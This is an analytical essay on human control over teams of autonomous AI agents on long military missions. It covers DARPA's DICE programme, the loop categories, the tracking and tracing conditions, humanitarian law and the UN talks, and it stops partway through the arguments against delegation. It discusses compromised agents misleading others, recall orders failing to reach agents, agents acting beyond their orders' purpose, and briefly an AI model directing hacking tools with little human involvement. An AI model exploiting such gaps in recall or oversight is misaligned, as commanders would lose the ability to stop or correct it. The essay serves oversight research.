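# Keeping human control over long autonomous missions by teams of AI agents in contested environments

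## What these missions are and why they strain human control

In a long autonomous mission, a team of AI agents operates for days or weeks with only occasional contact with the people responsible for it. Some agents may steer boats or aircraft, while others only plan. Much of the interest in these missions comes from armed forces, because an opponent can jam the radio link between a remotely piloted machine and its pilot. A machine that can carry on by itself is harder to stop this way, but it is also harder for its owners to stop. The standard of meaningful human control requires that people, and not only machines, effectively determine what such a team does, and that people answer for it.

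### Agents, teams and horizons

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or a vehicle. Many newer agents run on a large AI model, often a language model like those behind chatbots. The program gives the model a description of the task and the current situation, carries out the action the model produces, and feeds the result back to the model to get the next action. An action can be a database search, a message to another agent or a new heading for a boat. Engineers call each run of the model an inference step.

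Agents and vehicles need not match one to one. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency, describes a hypothetical drone with three agents, one each for navigation, perception and the network link. If the team needed a router more than a camera, it could switch the drone from surveillance to relaying messages.

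A team is heterogeneous when its agents differ in role, equipment or underlying model. DARPA wants teams that can include agents from several vendors, and argues that a group of specialists can often outperform one larger model on a complex task. This variety makes supervision harder, because a supervisor who has learned how one model responds to an instruction may still know little about how another will.

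"Long-horizon" can refer to clock time or to the number of reasoning steps. Clock time determines how long supervisors must wait and how much the world can change in the meantime. A buoy that wakes once a day for a month has a long mission by the clock but a very short one in steps, while a planning program can run through thousands of steps in an afternoon. When a prospective bidder asked whether agents had to stay aligned with their mission for hours, days or weeks, DARPA answered in its *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) that the programme counts inference steps, not clock time. Steps matter because agents that do well on short tasks often lose coherence over many exchanges. The most demanding target in the call for proposals is 10,000 steps, which an agent on a three-week mission would use up by reasoning about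 once every three minutes.

### What an opponent can do

In a contested environment, an opponent actively disrupts communication, sensing or the agents themselves. Jamming overwhelms radio links or satellite navigation with noise, so agents cannot reach each other or their supervisors and may not know exactly where they are. Deception leaves the links working but corrupts the information agents receive, for example through decoys, false signals or misleading text planted where an agent will read it. An opponent can also destroy an agent or capture it, physically or through its software. A captured agent is a compromised agent, and its messages may still look normal.

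The agents in the team cannot easily tell these cases apart. A boat that stops answering may have lost its antenna or sunk, and one that still answers may have been captured. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026), a briefing by the programme's manager, lists as a weakness of present multi-agent systems that the compromise of one agent can cascade through all the others. DARPA's programme addresses only some of these problems. It includes unreliable and denied communications, but it focuses on attacks against the models and the information they receive, and it excludes attacks on the underlying network.

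### Why lost links favour decentralised coordination

Most multi-agent systems today rely on central orchestration, in which one planner, human or machine, assigns all tasks and collects all results. This works well enough when the work is predictable, and DARPA expects it to remain the better choice for some jobs with well-defined workflows.

Its first objection to this arrangement in contested settings is that the planner is a single point of failure. If the planner is lost, the mission fails, and if an opponent compromises the planner, its errors reach every agent. A planner that runs on an AI model can also take in only so much text at once, and a large mission eventually exceeds that limit. Replanning also takes time, because news of a change has to reach the planner, which must then revise the plan and send it back. If a link on that path is cut, the agents beyond it must either wait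 or follow a plan that no longer fits.

Under decentralised coordination, the agents divide the work among themselves by exchanging messages, with no fixed central planner. In one scheme DARPA sketches, each agent takes on the part of a mission that suits its skills and offers the rest to the others. If an agent fails, the others reassign only its task. If jamming splits the team in two, each half can still do something useful, which is the main attraction for designers who expect to lose links. The size of this advantage is not yet known, and the first phase of DARPA's programme is meant to test whether decentralised teams outperform centrally orchestrated ones.

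A decentralised team has no central planner, so its human supervisor has no single plan to read and no single place to send an order to stop. DARPA tells bidders that agents will see only part of the collective, and it rules out any design that depends on a central, up-to-date record of which agents can communicate with which. The overview a supervisor would most want may therefore not exist anywhere in the team. In DARPA's sketch, the user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach, and it spreads from there. A recall order, meaning an authenticated command to stop the mission and withdraw, would presumably spread the same way, so an agent that had lost its links would receive it late or not at all.

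### DICE

DICE is the main public attempt to build teams of this kind. The "emergence" in its name is behaviour that arises from the interaction of many agents without being programmed into any one of them. The formal goal is a collective of heterogeneous agents that can carry out long missions in contested environments "while remaining under control". The programme's web page, DARPA's *DICE*, uses the phrase "under our control". In the call for proposals, DARPA imagines a force that works "without a human explicitly directing every action while remaining under human control". It is unclear how much the word "human" adds, because DARPA explains "controlled" as keeping the agents to their mission and roles within certain bounds, and it wants no continuous human intervention once a user has assigned the mission.

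The programme runs for 36 months in three phases. DARPA asks bidders to assume a start date of 1 February 2027 for budgeting, and the dates in the table are based on it.

| Phase | Length | Focus | Simulated agents | Messages per mission | Notional dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | Decentralisation | 500 | 5,000 | February to October 2027 |
| 2 | 15 months | Resistance to attack | 5,000 | 50,000 | November 2027 to January 2029 |
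| 3 | 12 months | Scale | 100,000 | 1 million | February 2029 to January 2030 |

The number of agents grows two-hundredfold, but the number of messages per agent stays at ten for an entire mission. DARPA calls these figures notional, and the teams that run the tests will refine them. If the ratio holds, the agents will exchange very few messages, which suits a jammed environment but leaves a supervisor little traffic from which to reconstruct what happened.

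The programme runs entirely in simulation. DARPA excludes developing and deploying real-world autonomous systems, and it will accept coarse models of the physical world so that the simulation can grow. Success would therefore be much stronger evidence about how agents coordinate than about how such a team copes with salt water, worn-out batteries or a real jammer.

Bidding closed on 25 August 2026. DARPA expects to make several awards and has declined to disclose the funding. It does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

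### Demand, and what is already in use

DICE's research results are years away, but the US military is already reorganising itself around uncrewed systems. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robot warfare command, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), on a level with the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services is to add its own component command.

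By December the command had an approved mission but no commander and no basis in law. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, but the mission statement does not mention how people will supervise them. This does not prove a demand for teams of AI agents in particular, since a remotely piloted drone is also uncrewed. But a force that buys uncrewed machines in bulk will struggle to find a pilot for each, which favours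 machines that need less human attention.

Little public information is available on present use. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, briefly mentions that drone swarms have appeared in the Middle East and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but this does not show how many of them coordinate among themselves or keep working when jammed. More detail is available on a test flight in Oklahoma. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes how Hivemind, an AI pilot made by the US company Shield AI, flew a mixed team of aircraft without a human steering each one. One aircraft, a V-BAT, stayed up as a radio relay between the ground station and several faster Hornet drones. The operators loaded mission plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, and Hivemind adjusted the formation to fit.

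This was a company's demonstration, not combat, and it supports only limited conclusions. The relay was there to keep the ground station in touch with the Hornets, so the flight is evidence that a team can maintain a link, but little evidence of what a team does after losing one. Defence Blog lists the usual outcomes for a drone that can no longer receive signals from the ground: it falls back on a plan made before launch, flies home, or carries on without being able to respond to new information. Any of these may be tolerable on a flight of an hour or two, but over three weeks they would result in very different missions.

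### The example mission

An invented mission makes the problem concrete. A team of agents watches a strait for 21 days while an opponent tries to hinder it.

- The team has 40 agents: 12 boats, 20 aircraft and 8 planning programs. Between them they run on three different AI models.
- A contact window, in which the team and its supervisors can exchange messages, is due every 12 hours and lasts 20 minutes. There are 42 windows in all, and each one fails with probability one half.
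- The team may observe freely.
- It may jam radars at most 8 times in the whole mission.
- It may use lethal force only if a named officer approves.

Under the rules on action, the team's delegated authority covers observation and the eight uses of jamming, but not lethal force. Delegated authority is the set of actions the team may take without asking a person first.

If every window worked, the supervisors would have 14 hours of contact out of 504. With half of the windows lost, they can expect about 7 hours, so the chance that anyone can reach the team at a random moment is about 1 in 72.

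Suppose that four hours after a window closes, an aircraft detects a fast boat heading straight for a merchant ship in what looks like an attack. The next window is seven hours and forty minutes away and is as likely to fail as to open. The rule on lethal force is clear that the team cannot fire without the officer's approval, which it does not have. People on the merchant ship may die as a result, a risk that whoever wrote the rule accepted in advance. Whether to jam the radar on the nearby coast is a harder decision. Jamming it might spoil the attack, but it might also blind a rescue service or persuade a nervous opponent that a war has started. The team has uses of jamming left and needs no one's permission, so the agents have to make a judgement that most people would want a human to make.

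Humans may be unreachable just when their decisions matter most. In the example, each contact window has an even chance of failing, whatever else is happening. This is optimistic, because a real opponent chooses when to jam, and the obvious time is just before doing something the team's supervisors would want to know about. Good contact in quiet weeks is therefore weak evidence that contact will hold in a crisis.

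Before radio, naval captains also spent months out of touch and acted on written orders. But a captain was a person, who could recognise that the orders no longer fitted the situation and whom a court could question afterwards. A planning program cannot be held to account in court. To control the team while it is out of contact, people have to set its limits beforehand and tell the agents what to do when no answer comes.

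## Deciding what counts as human control

Anyone who approves the watch on the strait needs a standard to judge it by. The most useful standard available is meaningful human control, as the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it in 2018. It requires the team of agents to respond to its people's reasons for wanting it to act or hold back, and at least one person to understand the team well enough to answer for what it does. Having an officer formally in charge is not enough, because an officer is always in charge on paper.

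Militaries and lawyers more often ask whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". Reviewers need to know these terms because official documents rely on them. But the terms suit weapons that finish their work in minutes, and they are a poor guide to a mission with at most two contact windows a day.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a weapon system finds, selects and engages a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the loop terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

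- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in by itself on an aircraft the pilot chose belongs here. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous.
- Human on the loop: the system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: once someone has activated the system, it selects and engages targets with no further human involvement.

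These labels describe how people use a machine as much as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its US maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. New standing orders could move the same aircraft into a different category. Outsiders also struggle to tell which category applied. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya, where it reportedly attacked retreating forces without a data link to its operator, and its manufacturer rejects that description.

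Long gaps in contact are a further problem because a human on the loop has to be watching. In the strait, supervisors can watch for 20 minutes and then not again for at least 11 hours and 40 minutes. From a random moment, the average wait for a working window is about 18 hours. That is six hours until the next scheduled window, plus twelve because one window fails, on average, before supervisors get through. With a wait that long, their power to halt the team will not prevent much.

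The rule on lethal force keeps the officer in the loop, which seems safer, but the definition doesn't limit how old the officer's decision can be. Suppose an aircraft reports a suspected minelayer during a communication window, the officer approves an attack before the window closes, and the team attacks five hours later. The attack still counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, even though no one has looked at the vessel for five hours. The officer may also have rushed the decision, because an answer that isn't ready within 20 minutes has to wait for the next window that works, which is on average a day later.

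Real operations already blur this line. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, as Just Security describes it, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths after losing the radio link, identify and rank targets with onboard cameras, and detonate on impact. Humans were in the loop, but they had left part of the choice of what to hit to the drones.

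The labels also cover only one kind of act. The team in the strait has a human in the loop for lethal force but not for jamming. The labels don't cover the work of the eight planning programs, which decide where to look and which sightings to send or leave out during a 20-minute window. Those choices determine what the officer gets to decide. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) observes that software has already filtered, scored and ranked whatever an operator sees. Longo therefore considers a human in the loop insufficient and wants people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, from its design through to the review afterwards.

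### Where meaningful human control comes from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group is named after the provision of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It started from two arrangements that most people would reject: a machine applying force with no human control at all, and a person pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation. The group included the word "meaningful" to rule out the second arrangement.

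The phrase spread quickly, partly because it set no threshold, so governments could endorse it while meaning different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it more precisely, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to people and machines together and arrived at two conditions.

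The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this condition would stop if the facts changed so that these people had good reason to want it to stop.

The second is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

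Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A modern lift has no attendant, but it meets both conditions reasonably well. Its doors reopen when an arm gets in the way, as the designers and the owner would want, and there are people who understand the mechanism and answer for it. A pilot with both hands on the controls can still fail the tracing condition if nobody has explained what the autopilot will do next. This account is useful for long missions because a standard that demanded a permanent link would rule out the watch on the strait regardless of the details.

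Tracking has two weaknesses. People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, since the commander, the designers and the fishermen in the strait may want different things. Tracking also depends partly on what the system would do in situations that have not arisen, so a clean record is only limited evidence of it.

### Tracking and tracing in the strait

Suppose the planners set the limit of eight jamming uses because each use may endanger civilian traffic or alarm a nervous government. A team that only counts uses would obey the limit without tracking the reason for it. It could use all eight on the first night against a harbour radar that is guiding a ferry through fog, without breaking the rule. To meet the tracking condition, the agents would have to hold back in that case even with uses left. They could ask for guidance instead, but with an average wait of 18 hours, asking will often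 amount to doing nothing.

Tracking depends on accurate information as well as good instructions, so an opponent can defeat it without compromising most of the team. If one compromised agent persuades the others that a rescue helicopter is a bomber, they may report it as a threat and jam the radar guiding the helicopter, even though each is acting on what it takes to be the commander's reasons.

Naming an officer for lethal force, as the rules do, makes tracing look easier but does not by itself satisfy the tracing condition. The officer also has to understand what the team can do, and the team runs on three different models. If one model labels a boat a "probable" hostile at 60% confidence and another does so at 90%, an officer who has learned to read only one of them will misjudge the other's reports. The engineers may know the models well but nothing about shipping in the strait. On a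 strict reading, the condition requires one person to know enough about both.

The rules do not make anyone responsible for jamming. If the fifth use blinds a coastguard station during a rescue, the commander who signed the mission order can reply that it permitted eight uses in general but did not approve this one specifically. This is a small instance of the responsibility gap that critics of delegation worry about. Someone will probably still be blamed. Longo uses "moral crumple zone" for the tendency of blame to fall on the operator nearest the system when nobody has assigned responsibility beforehand. In the strait, that would be whoever was on duty when the next window opened and news of the incident arrived.

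Under its current rules, the mission fails the tracing condition for jamming, and nothing in them shows that it meets the tracking condition. The commander can easily fix the tracing failure before launch by naming an officer for jamming, making sure that officer has watched the team in exercises, and having the officer accept responsibility for all eight uses. The tracking problem takes more work to fix, because someone has to write limits that reflect their purpose and then check that the agents follow them.

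### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that meaningful human control is the wrong standard for armed forces because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. As robots become more capable, the human role moves from controlling to commanding, and in their view the older standard then holds back useful systems. They propose "meaningful human command" in its place.

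Their model is mission command, which grew out of the Prussian army about 150 years ago and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. The commander states the purpose, the method and the desired end state, sets the level of risk, and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. This suits officers who lose touch with headquarters, so it is a natural model for a team cut off by jamming.

The proposal is right to criticize micro-management. Supervisors with at most 40 minutes of contact a day cannot direct 40 agents in detail, and rules that assume they can will fail in the first week. But this criticism does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which does not require detailed steering. Tracking is close to what a good commander wants from a subordinate, who should understand the aim of an order and depart from its exact wording when following it no longer serves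 that aim.

An obvious objection to Hepworth and colleagues is that commanders do not control a team they cannot correct. Their own summary of mission command lists monitoring and assessing the situation and its progress as one of four functions. A commander who gives a captain wide discretion can replace the captain the next day, but the team in the strait may be unreachable for several days. Trust between officers also rests on shared training and on knowing that anyone who abuses that trust faces a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this objection. When they assess whether machines can satisfy the principles of mission command, they answer "yes and no" for several of them, depending on the context.

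Replacing "control" with "command" also does not remove the need for tracing, because the quoted Australian doctrine lists accountability as one of the five elements of command. It seems better to use both ideas. Mission command is a sensible way to give the team its task, and meaningful human control is the test of whether the people who gave the task that way have kept enough control over the result.

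### What DICE means by control

DICE is closer to command than to control, because a user assigns the mission and the agents must then keep to it without continuous human intervention. One bidder asked DARPA how strictly it meant "controlled", and whether the same starting conditions had to produce the same behaviour. DARPA answered that it expects statistical guarantees rather than identical behaviour, and the testers will judge control mainly by measuring how the collective performs.

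Alignment with the mission is only part of tracking, though it may be the hardest part to engineer. A team can carry out its assigned mission without responding to the reasons behind it. If the two sides sign a ceasefire on day nine, a perfectly aligned team with no contact will keep jamming radars. A statistical guarantee, such as 99 out of 100 simulated missions staying within bounds, helps a commander decide whether to launch, but it provides no way to intervene if the real mission goes out of bounds.

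DICE offers less on tracing. In its answers to bidders, DARPA never asks for a person who understands the team. For closed models, whose makers do not reveal their inner workings, DARPA assumes that developers can see only what standard agent software exposes, which limits what anyone could learn about why an agent acted. When a bidder asked whether the tests would cover a team's ability to preserve "authority boundaries" as well as its ability to coordinate, DARPA only referred the bidder to the call for proposals. Asked about teams that include people, DARPA replied that the simulation could include simulated humans but did not require them.

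These are reasonable choices for a research programme that runs only in simulation, and DARPA leaves room for proposals that make agents easier to observe. The risk comes later, when a buyer receives a DICE technique labelled "controlled". A reviewer should treat DICE results as evidence that agents can stay on task and look elsewhere for evidence that a human controls them.

### When the law needs a judgement

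The law also requires human judgement, and the timing of that judgement matters. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, has three main rules on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

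These duties fall on states and people, not on machines, so a person has to make the judgements. Each one concerns circumstances that can change between a weapon's launch and its effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), gives the example of a civilian bus that troops borrow. By the time a weapon strikes it, the bus may be carrying only civilians again.

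Just Security describes a similar problem with tanks. Reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be responsible if the hunt went wrong. The team in the strait spends more than 11 hours at a time out of contact, even when every window works.

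How quickly an approval goes out of date depends on the target. Warships, tanks and military radars are military objectives by nature, and that rarely changes. Other objects are military objectives only because of their use, purpose or location, which can change within hours. A speedboat carrying an assault team at noon may be carrying only fishing gear by four. People can change status even faster, since nobody may attack a combatant who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. An approval to attack a frigate at anchor might reasonably last until the next window, but one for the speedboat should probably lapse within minutes unless someone keeps watching it.

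Proportionality is also hard for an isolated team to judge, even with better cameras, because military advantage depends on the course of the war, which the team cannot see. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage on day two but none on day nine, because the ships it was tracking have gone home.

Lawyers do not generally regard jamming as an attack in itself, because humanitarian law defines an attack as an act of violence. But commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so they still have a legal duty to consider the ferry in the fog.

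None of this outlaws a delay between decision and effect. A long-range missile, for example, strikes some time after a person chose its target. The legal issue is whether the people who decide can foresee the circumstances well enough. For a team out of contact, this favours targets whose nature does not change and approvals that expire.

### The US directive

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require a person to steer it.

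This seems too vague to settle much, but the directive's testing rules are more specific and suit the strait better than the loop terms do. Tests must show that a weapon can complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A team in a communications blackout cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. The weapon must also be retested if its operating state changes, for example because it has learned something new.

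A covered weapon system also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress must receive notice of any waiver.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many news reports say it does. According to Just Security, it means that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of fully autonomous offensive weapons. The two readings are compatible because the directive allows such weapons in principle but requires them to pass a review first. No public report shows that an offensive one has passed, although the Pentagon has not ruled it out.

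The larger problem for a mixed team is the directive's scope. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it could exclude the planning programs in the strait, even though they shape every decision about force. Just Security expects this problem to grow as autonomy moves from single weapons into networks of connected platforms, and says it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out many steps would fit.

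In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum, apparently the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That deadline passed by late October at the latest, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The January 2023 text therefore remains the one to apply, though anyone planning a mission for 2027 should check for a newer version.

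### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), in its version of 18 December, lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Several apply directly to missions like the one in the strait.

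| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Position of the example mission |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Radars only for jamming; no limit for lethal force beyond the officer's approval |
| Limit the duration | 21 days for the mission, but no limit on the life of an approval |
| Limit the area | The strait, without a defined boundary |
| Limit the number of engagements | 8 uses of jamming; no cap on lethal force |
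| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human | Unclear, because the rules do not settle what the planning programs may change |
| Allow timely deactivation, or make the system deactivate itself | A recall order may take a day or more, so the agents must be able to stop by themselves |

The "and/or" in the last measure means that a team nobody can reach may still comply if it shuts itself down, so the draft does not require a working link. The draft also prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.

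The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, the report kept a description of autonomous weapons, the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and any international law other than humanitarian law. The report also lost the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This last cut matters most for tracing responsibility to a person, because people cannot properly answer for a system they can't predict or explain.

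It is less clear whether the adopted report kept the draft's four limits, on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's presentation of the report mentions them. The chair told states that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The measure on mission parameters seems to have lasted in some form until the final evening, because a United Nations transcript from just before the adoption records Turkey's understanding that paragraph 36D does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. A reviewer can use the four limits as good practice, but would need to read paragraph 36 of the adopted report before citing them as agreed by states.

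The report's description of an autonomous weapon could also cover more of the team than the US directive does. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other technology that works together and could find, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator stepping in. The chair stressed that capability is the deciding factor. If only its orders stop the team from firing without approval, the team arguably falls under this description, even though its commander keeps a human in the loop.

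Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording could also cover sensors and analysis programs whose output feeds a weapon. On that reading, the eight planning programs would be part of the weapon, and states might have to include them in a legal review.

The chair also put on record that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system chooses within it, the system counts as autonomous. An officer who approves an attack on three boats that the team has just photographed has selected the targets, but one who approves attacks on "fast boats approaching merchant ships" has left the selection to the team.

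States remain far apart on what should follow. The United States does not support a ban, and has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient. It calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, which would make the standard very hard to fail.

On the other side, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty in September. The number had risen to 98 by the middle of the Review Conference in November, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a release from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. Austria, one of the more outspoken of the 98, complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute, and argued that another mandate merely to talk would resolve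 nothing.

The ICRC also wants a treaty, with two rules that the experts' report lacks. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a limit that was gone from the experts' draft by July. If the team in the strait were ever allowed to fire by itself, the second rule would let it attack a warship but not a civilian speedboat turned into a weapon. The ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the Review Conference, to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

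The conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, which 98 supporters could not overcome because the conference required consensus. For the next few years, planners of such missions will therefore work under existing humanitarian law and their own country's policy. Neither requires them to apply the tracking and tracing conditions, so a reviewer who wants that standard will have to insist on it.

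### Questions for a reviewer

1. For each kind of action the team can take without asking, who answers for it by name, and has that person seen the team work under similar conditions?
2. What is the reason for each limit, and what will the agents do when following the limit would defeat the reason?
3. How old can a human approval be when the team acts on it?
4. Which changes in circumstances would make an approved action unlawful, and can the team detect them while it is out of contact?
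5. If the commander decided to stop the mission at the worst possible moment, how long would it take until the last agent stopped?
6. Which agents decide what the supervisors see, and how would anyone notice that something important was missing?
7. Does a technical barrier prevent the team from using force without approval, or only an instruction?
8. Which of these answers would change if the opponent chose when contact failed?

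## Deciding whether to delegate at all

If the commander delegated nothing, every agent in the strait would stop or go home whenever it lost contact. The team would then work for about 7 of the mission's 504 hours, which amounts to cancelling the mission. The commander therefore has to decide which actions to delegate. The best arguments for autonomy support letting agents move, watch and look after themselves without asking, but they are much weaker as arguments for letting agents use force.

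### Arguments for letting the team act alone

The most basic argument concerns the control link.

1. A team that depends on a link to behave safely becomes dangerous when it loses the link.
2. An opponent can jam the link, trace its signals to the people at the other end, or hijack it and send false orders.
3. Dependence on the link is therefore a danger in itself, and a team that can work without it is safer.

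Opponents do exploit links. In the late 2000s, Iraqi insurgents used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from US Predator drones. But a team without a link can stay safe by doing very little, such as circling or sailing home. The argument therefore shows that agents need a safe response to lost contact, which takes much less autonomy than letting them act freely. Defenders of autonomy can answer that if the team withdraws whenever it loses contact, an opponent can end a three-week mission by switching on a jammer. That is a good reason to let the agents stay and keep watching, but not to do without a link, because the commander needs one to recall them.

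The argument from speed is that if machines attack faster than people can respond, and a late defence fails, defenders have to let machines respond too. DARPA justifies DICE this way, arguing that conflicts "unfolding at machine speed" will need autonomous collectives. Some of the clearest evidence comes from computer networks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's own model, Claude, directed freely available hacking tools with little human involvement and broke into several networks at once.

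The same researchers, who work at the US Army's cyber institute, report that many defensive agents pick countermeasures quickly but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. So speed is a reason to delegate narrow reactions, such as cutting off an intruder or dodging a missile, while people keep the decisions that depend on context. Little in the strait happens at machine speed. A boat doing 40 knots needs 15 minutes to cover ten nautical miles, which is enough time for an officer with a working link, but there usually isn't one.

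Supporters of uncrewed forces also argue that they protect people. A crewed patrol in a contested strait puts sailors at risk, and if the strait must be patrolled, machines can take their place. By itself, this supports remote control as much as autonomy, because a remote pilot isn't on the boat either. But remote pilots need relay stations and ground crews, sometimes within reach of an opponent who can trace their signals. How many more lives autonomy saves than remote control depends on how close to the opponent those people would have to work.

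A team that can act alone may also fail more gradually. When a decentralised team loses agents, it should lose only their tasks, so people have more time to react than they would after a sudden collapse. The evidence for this is thin, since experiments so far have used fewer than 50 agents on simple missions such as gathering resources, according to DARPA's briefing. A resilient team is also harder to stop, because a mission that can survive the loss of half its agents can also continue when a recall order reaches only half of them. Designers can reduce this conflict between resilience and control by letting isolated agents keep sailing while their permission to jam expires.

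Finally, remote human decisions may be worse than an agent's. A distant officer sees a delayed and compressed picture, people judge badly from poor pictures, and an agent on the scene may see more. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a white car by drone for hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. But they had a live link and hours of video, and an agent with the same assumptions might also have misread what they saw. This argument can't support delegating force until someone has compared agents and officers on the same cases, including cases that an opponent has staged. Until then, refusing to authorize force is the safer option for an officer with a poor picture.

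### Arguments against

Copies of a model tend to share weaknesses, so one flaw can make many agents fail together. This is called a common-mode failure, and while the team is out of contact, nobody sees it until later. The 40 agents in the strait share three models. If one model mistakes a fishing fleet's lamps for signals, a dozen or more agents may make the same mistake for the 18 hours that supervisors need, on average, to reach them. Engineers can correct every copy of a model with one update, but only when they have contact. People also repeat errors, because they share training and doctrine, but a crew of 40 people is more likely to include someone who objects.

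Tests also understate how often errors will happen once an opponent starts looking for them. If a model misidentifies one boat in a thousand during trials, an opponent who finds out which kind of boat it was can send that kind every day. Opponents can exploit only the mistakes they discover, and armies have always fooled people too, with dummy tanks and false radio traffic. But an opponent who captures one agent can practise on it in private, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

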